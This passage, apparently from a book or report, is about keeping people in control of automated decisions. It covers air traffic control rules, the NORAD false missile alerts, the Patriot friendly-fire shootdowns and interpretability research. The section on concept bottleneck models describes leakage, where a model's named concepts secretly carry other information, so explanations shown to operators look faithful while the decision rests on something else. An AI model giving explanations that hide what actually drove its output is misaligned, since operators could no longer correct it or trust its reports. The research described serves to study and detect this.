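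Westin's thesis raises the related ethical concern that a system imitating its user can gain trust regardless of how reliable it is. Imitation can also preserve inefficient habits. In the right-angle example, an adviser that had learned to send B behind A would have added three times as much distance to the two flights as the optimiser's plan.

Cocchioni and colleagues want future systems to look for the best solution rather than purely imitate the controller. The system should adjust its solution to the controller's preferences where possible and, when the two conflict, explain why its solution is better. They also think that a controller short of time may need to know only how much separation the advice will achieve. The controller could easily check that explanation against the radar display, but it would not show why the system chose one aircraft over another.

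### European rules and trials up to 2026

Air traffic control uses machine learning mostly to make predictions. Eurocontrol's centre in Maastricht, whose radar displays were a model for the MAHALO simulator, uses it to predict flight paths. In Britain, researchers on Project Bluebird have gone further and tested AI controllers in a simulation of English airspace. Corry (2026), in *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol*, reports that people from across the industry met in November 2026 to update Eurocontrol's report on AI in aviation.

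The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA sets out four levels:

| Level | What the AI does | A comparable system in air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Background analysis of past traffic |
| 1 | Assists a person who gathers information or decides | MAHALO's advice on conflicts |
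| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Advice that takes effect unless the controller objects |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | AERA 3, if the FAA had built it |

The comparisons in the last column are approximate, and neither AERA nor the MUFASA adviser used modern AI. But the comparisons show that a small design change can move a system up a level. In MUFASA, advice that needed consent differed from advice that took effect by itself only if the controller let the 15 seconds run out.

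EASA's guidance on machine learning covers explainability and human-AI teaming. It defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and at a suitable time. Timing matters because a controller with 15 seconds cannot read a long account of a neural network. The reliability requirement would rule out a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how the system actually produced its result.

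In November 2025 EASA turned this work into its first proposed AI rules for aviation. The EU's AI Act relies on aviation law to apply the Act's requirements for high-risk systems in this field, and EASA wrote the proposal in response. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the public had three months to comment. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to adapt the general rules to each part of aviation.

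According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the steps developers must take to show that a system can be trusted would depend on its authority and its effect on safety. EASA is also looking beyond human oversight at the moment of decision. It says a proposed new issue of its guidance adds level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, which MAHALO used for its optimised advice.

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards separate requirements for different parts of aviation. Air traffic control will need a way to check whether an explanation meets those requirements. Counting how often controllers accept the advice would not be enough, because in MUFASA they accepted more of it when they were busy. A better trial would include some unsafe advice, make part of that unsafe advice resemble the controller's own style,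 and count how much of the unsafe advice controllers rejected in the time they had.

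## Missile warning and air defence

Michie and Johnston thought people would struggle to judge certain machines, including the computers used to warn the United States of nuclear attack. In November 1979 and June 1980, these computers gave false warnings of Soviet missiles, and officers had only minutes to decide whether to believe them.

### The false alerts of 1979 and 1980

The North American air defence command, NORAD, received reports from satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engine, and from radars, which track the missile. Its computers in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, analysed the reports and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's main post, its backup, and the post of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain that the sensors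 for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four posts. Officers at the other three posts could therefore compare NORAD's conclusions with these sensors' data.

On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a Soviet attack got into the live warning system. According to the memos in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. The National Security Archive puts the total on the screens at 1,400 missiles of all kinds. Ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the president would command American forces in a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

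Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD was running the simulation on its own computers as a test, and the output somehow reached the regular display. NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure.

The fault in June 1980 was easier to explain. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other posts by sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a failed chip began changing some of the zeros to 2s, so that 000 could become 002 or 200. The Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen then cleared, and after a while it showed missiles launched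 from the Soviet Union.

NORAD's own screens showed no attack, and its staff could not see what their computer was sending out. Three days later they set up the system as it had been on 3 June to try to reproduce the error. The false warnings went out again, and bomber crews started their engines a second time. The GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, noted in 1985 that the faulty chip cost 46 cents.

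### Checking the sensors

In November, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within sixty seconds that something was wrong. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles. Odom and colleagues record that a conference of senior officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes from when the test data appeared to assess that no attack was under way.

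Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why officers rejected the June warnings. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. A Pentagon talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, mentions sudden jumps to counts such as 200 and 2000.

As with the stuck gauge at the heating plant, the data behind these alerts were false, but the officers and the computers used the same concept of a missile launch. The officers needed separate evidence to refute the report, and they got it through the direct lines from the sensors.

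A second line is valuable even if it is no more reliable than the first. NORAD's spokesmen estimated that its equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. Suppose that each line raises three false alarms a year, each lasting ten minutes, and that their faults are unrelated. Two alarms overlap if they start within ten minutes of each other, in either order. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so we should expect

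3 × 3 × 20 / 525,600

overlaps a year, or one in about 2,900 years.

The calculation fails if both lines carry the same mistake. In October 1979 a radar detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a missile launch. A direct line from that radar would have carried the same false report. The warning system therefore relied on both satellites and radars, since something that resembles a hot engine in satellite data may not resemble a missile on radar.

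The officers also had plenty of practice at rejecting alarms. In 1979 they held 78 conferences about detections of possible threats to North America, and none of the detections turned out to be an attack.

Sources disagree about how close the alerts came to disaster. Hart and Goldwater write that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war, because people evaluated the false data correctly. The GAO said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be right, since bomber crews started their engines but nobody came near to ordering an attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if the alerts had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Hart and Goldwater did worry that, if a real attack had followed the stray data, the controllers might still have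 been looking for the fault.

NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and installed a display of everything it sent out. It also got a separate test centre, which GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) priced at $16 million. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

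### How Patriot took a Tornado for a missile

The US Army's Patriot system is a stronger case of mismatch. It tracks objects in the air by radar and fires missiles at hostile ones. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three crew members.

Patriot's computer classifies each object it tracks, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. It uses the object's flight path and other characteristics, including whether the object answers a coded radio signal known as identification friend or foe (IFF). Operators see the result as an icon on a screen, as MIT Technology Review describes.

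The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), it had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF signal, got no answer, and fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed.

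The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many kinds in use around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The crew and the computer therefore used the label "anti-radiation missile" for different categories. The crew took it to mean a weapon coming to destroy their radar, but the computer applied it to any track that fitted certain broad limits and did not answer the signal. Some allied aircraft could fall inside those limits, but the crew could not tell this from the symbol on the screen.

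This mismatch is milder than the one over the heating plant's nameless region, because someone could have explained it to the crew. They might have received a message that the track was descending towards them like some missiles, that it had not answered, and that an aircraft landing with a broken transmitter would look the same. The message might not have stopped them from firing. If they had waited, the board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting is dangerous when the track is a real missile.

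Knowing how rare real missiles were would also have helped the crew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 allied flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days. Suppose a classifier correctly identified all nine missiles but also labelled two of the 41,000 flights as missiles. It would classify 99.995 percent of flights correctly, but 2 of its 11 missile alarms would be false.

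*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American units made 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against allied aircraft. The only "anti-radiation missile" they fired at was therefore the Tornado, one of the two aircraft.

Some of the trouble went back to Patriot's design. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, once asked an engineer where the logic of its automatic mode came from. The engineer said the contractor had adapted it from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) argues that this logic suited Safeguard but not Patriot, which works at lower altitudes in crowded airspace, where mistakes are much more likely.

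### The order that fired a missile

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby. They wanted time for a second look before the system could fire. But the units left the system in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so its response to the same order depended on a setting that was easy to forget:

| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
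|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Does not fire | Fires only if the operator approves |
| Automatic | Does not fire | Fires unless the operator stops it |

In April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The first available launcher fired automatically, and its missile destroyed the F/A-18. Hawley writes that the officer either did not know the units were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

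This was mode confusion, much like the captain's mistake with the altitude limit. The officer's mental model had a step between "ready" and "fire" that the system did not have in automatic mode. A single sentence saying that the launchers would now fire if they became ready would have corrected it.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) adds that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement offers little reassurance because they were all using Patriot equipment. None of them had the kind of separate check that let officers dismiss NORAD's warnings.

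An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because it judged that there was enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Missing signals and weak training

An equipment fault may explain the loss of the Tornado better than the computer's categories do. The British board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and that the cockpit gave no warning of it. If the Tornado had answered the encrypted signal, the computer would not have classed it as an anti-radiation missile and the missile crew would not have fired.

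A second, unencrypted signal might also have identified the aircraft, but the battery had never loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had a poor picture of the other aircraft around them.

The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted system performed "very poorly" throughout the war, as it had in many exercises, which makes the Tornado's failure to answer less unusual. If friendly aircraft often fail to answer, silence is weak evidence that a track is hostile, yet Patriot's criteria counted it against the Tornado. Better equipment would have saved this aircraft, and criteria that gave less weight to silence might have saved it too.

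Training is harder to separate from the mismatch. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had faded. The British board found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered general threats rather than the ones in Iraq, and did not focus on recognising false alarms.

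Hawley reports that a series of tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but operator training did not cover this. The crews practised routines until they were good at them and concluded that they were ready for combat. An Army board later wrote that Patriot was "too lethal" to entrust to crews trained to such a limited standard.

Weak training was part of the reason for the mismatch rather than a separate cause of the shootdown, because nobody had taught the crews what the computer's categories included. The IFF fault, the missing codes and the poor communications are rival explanations, since they would have endangered the Tornado even if the crews had understood the system perfectly.

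### When there is no time to understand

Even a well-trained crew needs time to think. The British board says the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, while Hawley says less than ten seconds. The board and Hawley may have started counting at different moments, but neither gives enough detail to tell.

By Michie and Johnston's estimates of human capacity, either period would be long enough to read a short warning and look at another screen, but not to work through a complicated decision from the beginning.

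The case for leaving people out of engagement decisions is strongest against ballistic missiles. Hawley, who is generally critical of Patriot's automatic mode, accepts that these engagements are too complex and too quick for people to control each step. A battery facing many missiles at once would have even less time for each. If an operator can only agree with the computer or delay it, asking for approval may lead to deaths and give the operator only the appearance of control.

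However, the people in charge can do much of the thinking beforehand. Long before the Tornado took off, someone could have asked which missiles Iraq had and narrowed the criteria to match. Commanders could have planned return routes that kept aircraft away from the batteries. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors of this kind. Operators who learn in advance which aircraft the computer is likely to misclassify need less explanation when a strange track appears.

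A short time limit also makes independent evidence more useful, because checking it can be much quicker than following the computer's reasoning. Officers started to doubt NORAD's November warning within a minute because the satellite data didn't match it, even though they knew nothing about the fault that had caused it. A Patriot crew with a good link to other radars might have made a similar check.

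A system built for the fastest attacks doesn't have to treat every track as a fast attack. The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not the conditions in Iraq, where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. It wanted operators to have more control. Hawley similarly complains that Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few points at which to influence its decisions.

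Adding people does not guarantee better decisions. General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley to study the shootings, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Bainbridge had warned that people do this kind of monitoring badly. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software with a larger command team, meant to give a better picture of the air battle. According to Hawley, simulated attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common. The crews had attended their training but had not reached the intended standard.

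### Software that suggests targets

Armed forces now also use AI to support decisions about targets on the ground, which often allow more time than an incoming missile does. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, a version of which NATO bought in 2025, combines satellite images, drone video and other reports, and marks possible targets on a map for officers to review.

How well an officer can check a mark depends on what the mark means. If the software marks an object as a tank, the officer may be able to look at the original image and disagree. A mark identifying a person as a member of an armed group is much harder to refute, especially if it rests on a combination of phone records and contacts that has no simpler description. Such a combination would be closer to the heating plant's nameless region than to anything in Patriot.

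In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted unnamed intelligence officers who said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the program as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. If the officers' account is accurate, the time pressure came from the length of the list, since nothing about the people on it required a decision in 20 seconds.

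There is some experimental evidence on whether people catch such systems' errors. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and gave some of them advice from an AI or a person. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so the results may not hold for officers who use a system every day. A closer test would give working officers good and bad recommendations under realistic time limits and count how many of the bad ones they rejected.

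The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09 (revised in January 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. A display that warned the Patriot officer about automatic mode would have served all these aims.

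The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot. It exempts some supervised systems from its special senior review if they defend occupied bases or vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks. In this, the directive partly accepts the argument from speed. Because it applies to weapons, a program that only suggests targets may fall largely outside it.

The EU's AI Act does not cover these programs either, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore does not require a system that selects targets to have the human oversight that Article 14 requires for a power grid.

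## Building machines around human concepts, or teaching people the machine's

Stop buttons, status lights and second sensors help operators who already have the concepts that a machine's decision depends on. For operators who lack those concepts, designers can build the machine around human concepts from the start, as Michie and Johnston proposed with soft automation, or researchers can work out which concepts the machine uses and teach them to people.

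### Rules written by experts and rules learned in parts

Mycin, the expert system that advised doctors on infections, used concepts doctors already had. One of its rules was that if a bacterium was rod-shaped, grew without oxygen and reacted in a certain way to a laboratory stain, there was some evidence that it was *Bacteroides*. A doctor could check each condition against the laboratory report and dispute the conclusion.

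A rule can use familiar concepts and still leave out its reason. In 1983, the computer scientist William Clancey questioned whether a loose collection of if-then rules was enough for people other than the author to change or teach from (recalled in Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, 2018). His best-known example was Mycin's rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. The rule was sound, but it didn't mention that the drug stains growing teeth, so a student could not tell when a dangerous infection justified breaking it.

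Writing out hundreds of rules was also slow work for experts. Computers could learn rules from examples instead, but the decision trees they produced for chess endings were too complicated for even chess experts to understand. In the early 1980s Alen Shapiro and Tim Niblett, who worked with Michie in Edinburgh, tried a compromise called structured induction. An expert divides the problem into smaller, named questions, and the computer learns a separate small tree for each. They applied it to the ending of king and pawn against king, where the task is to tell whether the side with the pawn can win.

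At the heating plant, an engineer might divide "should the valve close?" into whether the pressure is safe, whether the houses will stay warm and whether the pump can handle the load. Suppose each of these depends on four yes-or-no readings. A single decision tree using all twelve readings could need 2¹², or 4,096, branches. Three trees with four readings each need at most 16 branches per tree, and a fourth tree that combines their answers needs at most 8, for a total of at most 56. An operator who wanted to know why the valve had closed could start with the three familiar answers and look further into any that seemed wrong.

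This works only if the engineer has divided the problem correctly. If the right decision depends on a particular combination of pressure and pump readings that none of the three answers captures, the small trees cannot represent it. An expert also can't divide up a problem if nobody understands it well enough to name its parts.

### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models bring the same idea to neural networks. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines one as two parts joined end to end. A concept encoder, *g*, turns the input *x* into predictions about a list of named concepts, and a classifier head, *f*, turns those predictions into an answer:

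*y* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

People label the training examples with the concepts as well as the answers. The head never receives the original input, so its answer should depend only on the named concepts.

The system for reading chest X-rays that a senior radiologist corrected, described by Baskar and colleagues, works in much this way:

1. Neural networks examine the image and estimate the probability of each of several named findings, such as cloudy patches in the lung or an enlarged heart.
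2. A decision tree asks about these findings one at a time. It might ask whether the probability of cloudy patches is low, and then whether the probability of an enlarged heart is high.
3. The answers lead to a prediction of "Covid" or "not Covid", and the program prints the path through the tree as its explanation.

The radiologist assessed the predictions and explanations for 30 images:

| Radiologist's view of the explanation | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Radiologist unsure |
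|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Incomplete | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The radiologist accepted none of the explanations for the five wrong predictions, which is encouraging, although five is a small number. The radiologist could also check the image for a cloudy patch. Four of the 21 correct predictions had faulty explanations, so someone who checked only the predictions would have overrated the system's reasoning.

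This system predicted about as well as a single network without named findings. The loss of accuracy can be clearer on other tasks. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, who introduced concept bottleneck models under that name in 2020, tested them on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 named features such as wing colour. An ordinary network misidentified the species in about 17.5 percent of the photographs. A bottleneck model misidentified about 20 percent when they trained both parts together, and about 24 percent when they trained them separately. At grading arthritis from knee X-rays, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary network.

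The loss depends on how much the named concepts leave out. Suppose a heating controller can use only "mild night" and "low demand", each either true or false, so it can distinguish only four kinds of evening. If closing the valve is right on 90 percent of the mild evenings with low demand, the best policy is to close it on all of them and be wrong on the other 10 percent, however good the sensors are. A controller that could use the unnamed region of forty readings might have identified those exceptions. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues more generally that the choice of concepts limits how far a designer can improve accuracy and interpretability together.

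### How extra information gets through

The encoder usually reports each concept as a probability, and the exact value can encode information beyond the named concept. Suppose the heating controller's encoder learns to report a 92 percent chance of a mild night when the forty readings fall in the unnamed region, and 88 percent on other mild nights. The head learns to close the valve above 90 percent. The panel would show "mild night" on both kinds of evening and would seem to explain why the valve closed, but the decision would depend on whether the readings fell in the unnamed region.

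Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one kind with mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A predicted concept *Ĉ* leaks information about the answer *Y* if it carries more of it than the true concept *C* does:

*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

If half of all mild nights fall in the region, an operator who knows only that tonight is mild can do no better than chance at guessing whether it does. An operator who also knows whether the encoder reported 92 or 88 percent can tell for certain, so on mild nights the exact percentage leaks one bit of information.

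Training encourages leakage because it rewards correct answers. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) calls it a form of shortcut learning, and reports that it is weaker but still present when the concepts can only be yes or no. An encoder could output "not mild" on certain mild nights because that leads the head to the right action. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't worsen the model's performance.

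Some designs that recover the lost accuracy also leak more. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of one, which leaves more room for other information. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), such a model leaked nearly twice as much about the answer as an ordinary bottleneck model, scoring 0.098 compared with 0.052. Another design scored only 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image without using its concepts. A leakage score near zero can therefore mean either that the concepts carry only the information their names suggest or that the model doesn't use them. These figures come from one training run of each model.

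More revealing tests change the concepts and measure how the model's answers change. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two. The first shuffles the concepts, after which a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than guessing, which is 10 percent accuracy with ten categories. The second replaces the model's concept predictions with the true values. This should not lower accuracy, so if it does, the head was relying on something other than the concepts' meaning. A new design that models how concepts depend on one another showed no sign of leakage in either test, while an older one leaked strongly through its continuous concept values.

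The replacement test matters to operators because it imitates how they would correct the model. One attraction of a concept bottleneck is that a person who sees a wrong concept value can correct it and get a better answer. But if the concept values leak extra information about the answer, an accurate correction can make the answer worse.

A designer could instead give up on a pure bottleneck and let some information bypass the named concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* points out that forcing everything through them can substantially reduce accuracy. But the operator would then see an incomplete explanation, with no indication of how much it left out.

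### Michie's three criteria

If a machine has learned something that has no human name, people have to be taught it in some way. Michie set a standard for this teaching in 1988, as the last of three criteria for machine learning. A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data. A strong learner must also state what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner must teach its hypothesis to people, who must then perform better than they would by studying the same data alone.

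Most neural networks meet only the weak criterion, though they may still predict well. The ultra-strong criterion is useful because it doesn't depend on whether people like an explanation or feel they understand it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes meeting this criterion a goal for AI systems that do research, and adds that they should adapt their teaching to what each scientist already knows.

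Muggleton and colleagues made the criterion testable by defining a program's comprehensibility as how accurately people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly. In their first trial, 78 cognitive science students read short programs that defined relations in a family tree, such as grandparent, but gave them meaningless names such as "p". Students who worked out that "p" meant grandparent averaged 6.6 correct answers out of 7, compared with 5.0 for those who gave it the wrong name. For the harder concept of ancestor, the averages were 5.8 and 3.1. Working out the name may have helped, but some students may just have been better at both tasks.

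Inventing a concept can let a machine use fewer rules. Defining a great-grandparent with only "father" and "mother" takes eight rules, one for each possible chain of three parents. The program needs only three if it invents a concept that covers both fathers and mothers. That concept was "parent", which every student already knew, but the program called it "p1". There was only weak evidence that students scored better with the shorter version, and only under some conditions.

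In the second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in imaginary chemistry. People could not work out the relation from examples, but they applied it correctly once they saw the rule a learning program had found. This met Michie's ultra-strong criterion. However, the rule was very short, and people use the structure behind it whenever they talk about their families. The experiment shows that some relations are hard to discover but easy to understand once explained. It doesn't test whether people can learn a truly unfamiliar concept.

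### When a correct explanation makes people worse

Ai and colleagues tested the harder case of explaining a strategy. They used the disguised version of noughts and crosses with which they also estimated the limits of human learning. Their Island Game has three islands, each with three territories that contain various resources. A player wins by taking every territory on one island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations match those of noughts and crosses, but players can't see the rows and columns.

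Players answered 15 questions about the best move, practised on 9 positions, and then answered 15 more questions. During practice, everyone learned which of two moves was correct. Half of them also saw an explanation, in words and pictures, of why that move was right and the other wrong. A computer had derived the explanation from its own winning strategy.

The main comparison used 58 online participants with middling scores on the first questions, 29 in each group. The explanations improved performance on positions winnable in two moves (p = 0.028) but made no detectable difference on those winnable in one. People who received explanations did worse afterwards than before on positions winnable in three moves (p = 0.005). A sample of students was too small and uneven to settle the matter. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, partly because many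 adults already played it well.

The harmful explanations were correct, but Ai and colleagues think people learned only part of the three-move strategy and applied it as if it were the whole. People's written descriptions are consistent with this, since none of the 86 descriptions of a three-move win gave the full strategy. Similarly, an operator could remember that the controller closes the valve when demand is low and the pump is slow, but forget a third condition, and then predict its behavior less well than someone who had only watched it.

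Teaching in smaller steps can help. In the experiment on sorting, Ai and colleagues found that people with no background in programming sorted better if they learned to merge two sorted lists before tackling sorting as a whole. Some rediscovered the strategy of dividing the problem into parts. Adding explanations helped people adopt more efficient strategies.

Language models can now write explanations for almost anything, but people do not necessarily learn from fluent writing. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a separate study from the one by Muggleton and colleagues, tried to teach people a strategy for choosing the most informative examples to learn from. It compared people who taught themselves, people who read explanations from a system built on language models, and people who read short explanations by an expert. The generated explanations were not yet good enough to teach the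 strategy, and automatic scores of their quality poorly predicted how much people learned. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the first result may no longer hold, but the finding about quality scores is likely to hold for longer.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Chess provides the best evidence that experts can learn from a machine without any explanation in words. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract concepts from it that people did not already have.

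Schut and colleagues began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. For each position, they took AlphaZero's chosen line of play and some inferior lines from its search, and recorded the network's activity at every step. They then used a computer to find weights for the network's units that would score the chosen line above the inferior ones at every step, while relying on as few units as possible. Suppose three units have activity (5, 2, 4) at one step of the chosen line and (3, 2, 6) at the same step of an inferior line. A weight of 1 on the first unit and 0 on the others gives scores of 5 and 3, so the first unit alone is enough for this step. They called each set of weights that worked at all the steps a concept.

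They looked for concepts in two late layers of the network, because AlphaZero's own games produced more varied activity there than games by human grandmasters did. In one of these layers, the activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters'. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, also found that the later layers of a strong chess network encoded human concepts less accurately. Its early layers encoded familiar ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy, and its deeper layers did so with only 50 to 65 percent.

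Most of the candidates turned out to be useless, and Schut and colleagues applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They took a half-trained version of AlphaZero that chose the finished version's move in fewer than a fifth of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, keeping the concept only if the training helped. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
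- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining concept from patterns of activity in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in human games. If AlphaZero's patterns did not always work better, they dropped the concept. This removed a further 27.1 percent.

Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new ones based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

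| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

For example, in one puzzle a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could sacrifice the queen several moves later and come out ahead. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

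Every grandmaster improved, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error seems too small, because the spread of gains and losses implies at least 0.3, though the average gain would probably still be above zero. The new puzzles may have been easier by chance, and no comparison group studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions. The grandmasters may therefore have learned to expect strange moves in general, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge.

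*AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research showing that human Go players improved after AlphaGo, partly by departing from traditional strategies. They had years to study its games and thousands of people to discuss them with.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned patterns that still have no names, so they would struggle to discuss them or say which one applied. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people should coin new words for machine concepts, much as chess players coined "fork" for an attack on two pieces at once. A useful word has to be general enough to apply often and precise enough to be informative.

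One objection is that existing words can describe anything if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues agree, but reply that it would be impractical to describe a house every time one wanted to mention it. Short words also combine easily, as in "houseboat". They concede that having a word for a concept isn't the same as understanding it.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a small language model in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a new word to the model, which represents each word as a list of numbers, and adjusted only the new word's numbers. In the training examples, requests containing the word were followed by a particular kind of reply, such as a one-sentence answer. After training, including the word in a request was enough to get such replies. Across seven concepts, including flattery and wrong answers,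 the new words closed an average of 92 percent of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples.

The researchers then asked the model what its new words meant. They checked each description by substituting it for the word in the request and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. Longer descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words, scoring 83 percent on average. But the description of a word that made the model use "like" more often scored only 32 percent, so it missed much of what the word did.

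The model suggested "lack" as a synonym for its one-sentence word. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. A larger model also gave much shorter replies. The word therefore passed the test as a description of what the model was doing, although no English speaker would understand it that way. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

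The test can show that a description affects the machine as it should, but researchers need a separate test of whether people understand the description. The researchers had also chosen most of the concepts and could already name them. At the heating plant, an engineer could give the region of forty readings an invented name and display it on the panel. Operators would not mistake this name for a concept they already knew, as they could with "low demand", but they would have to see many examples before they understood it.

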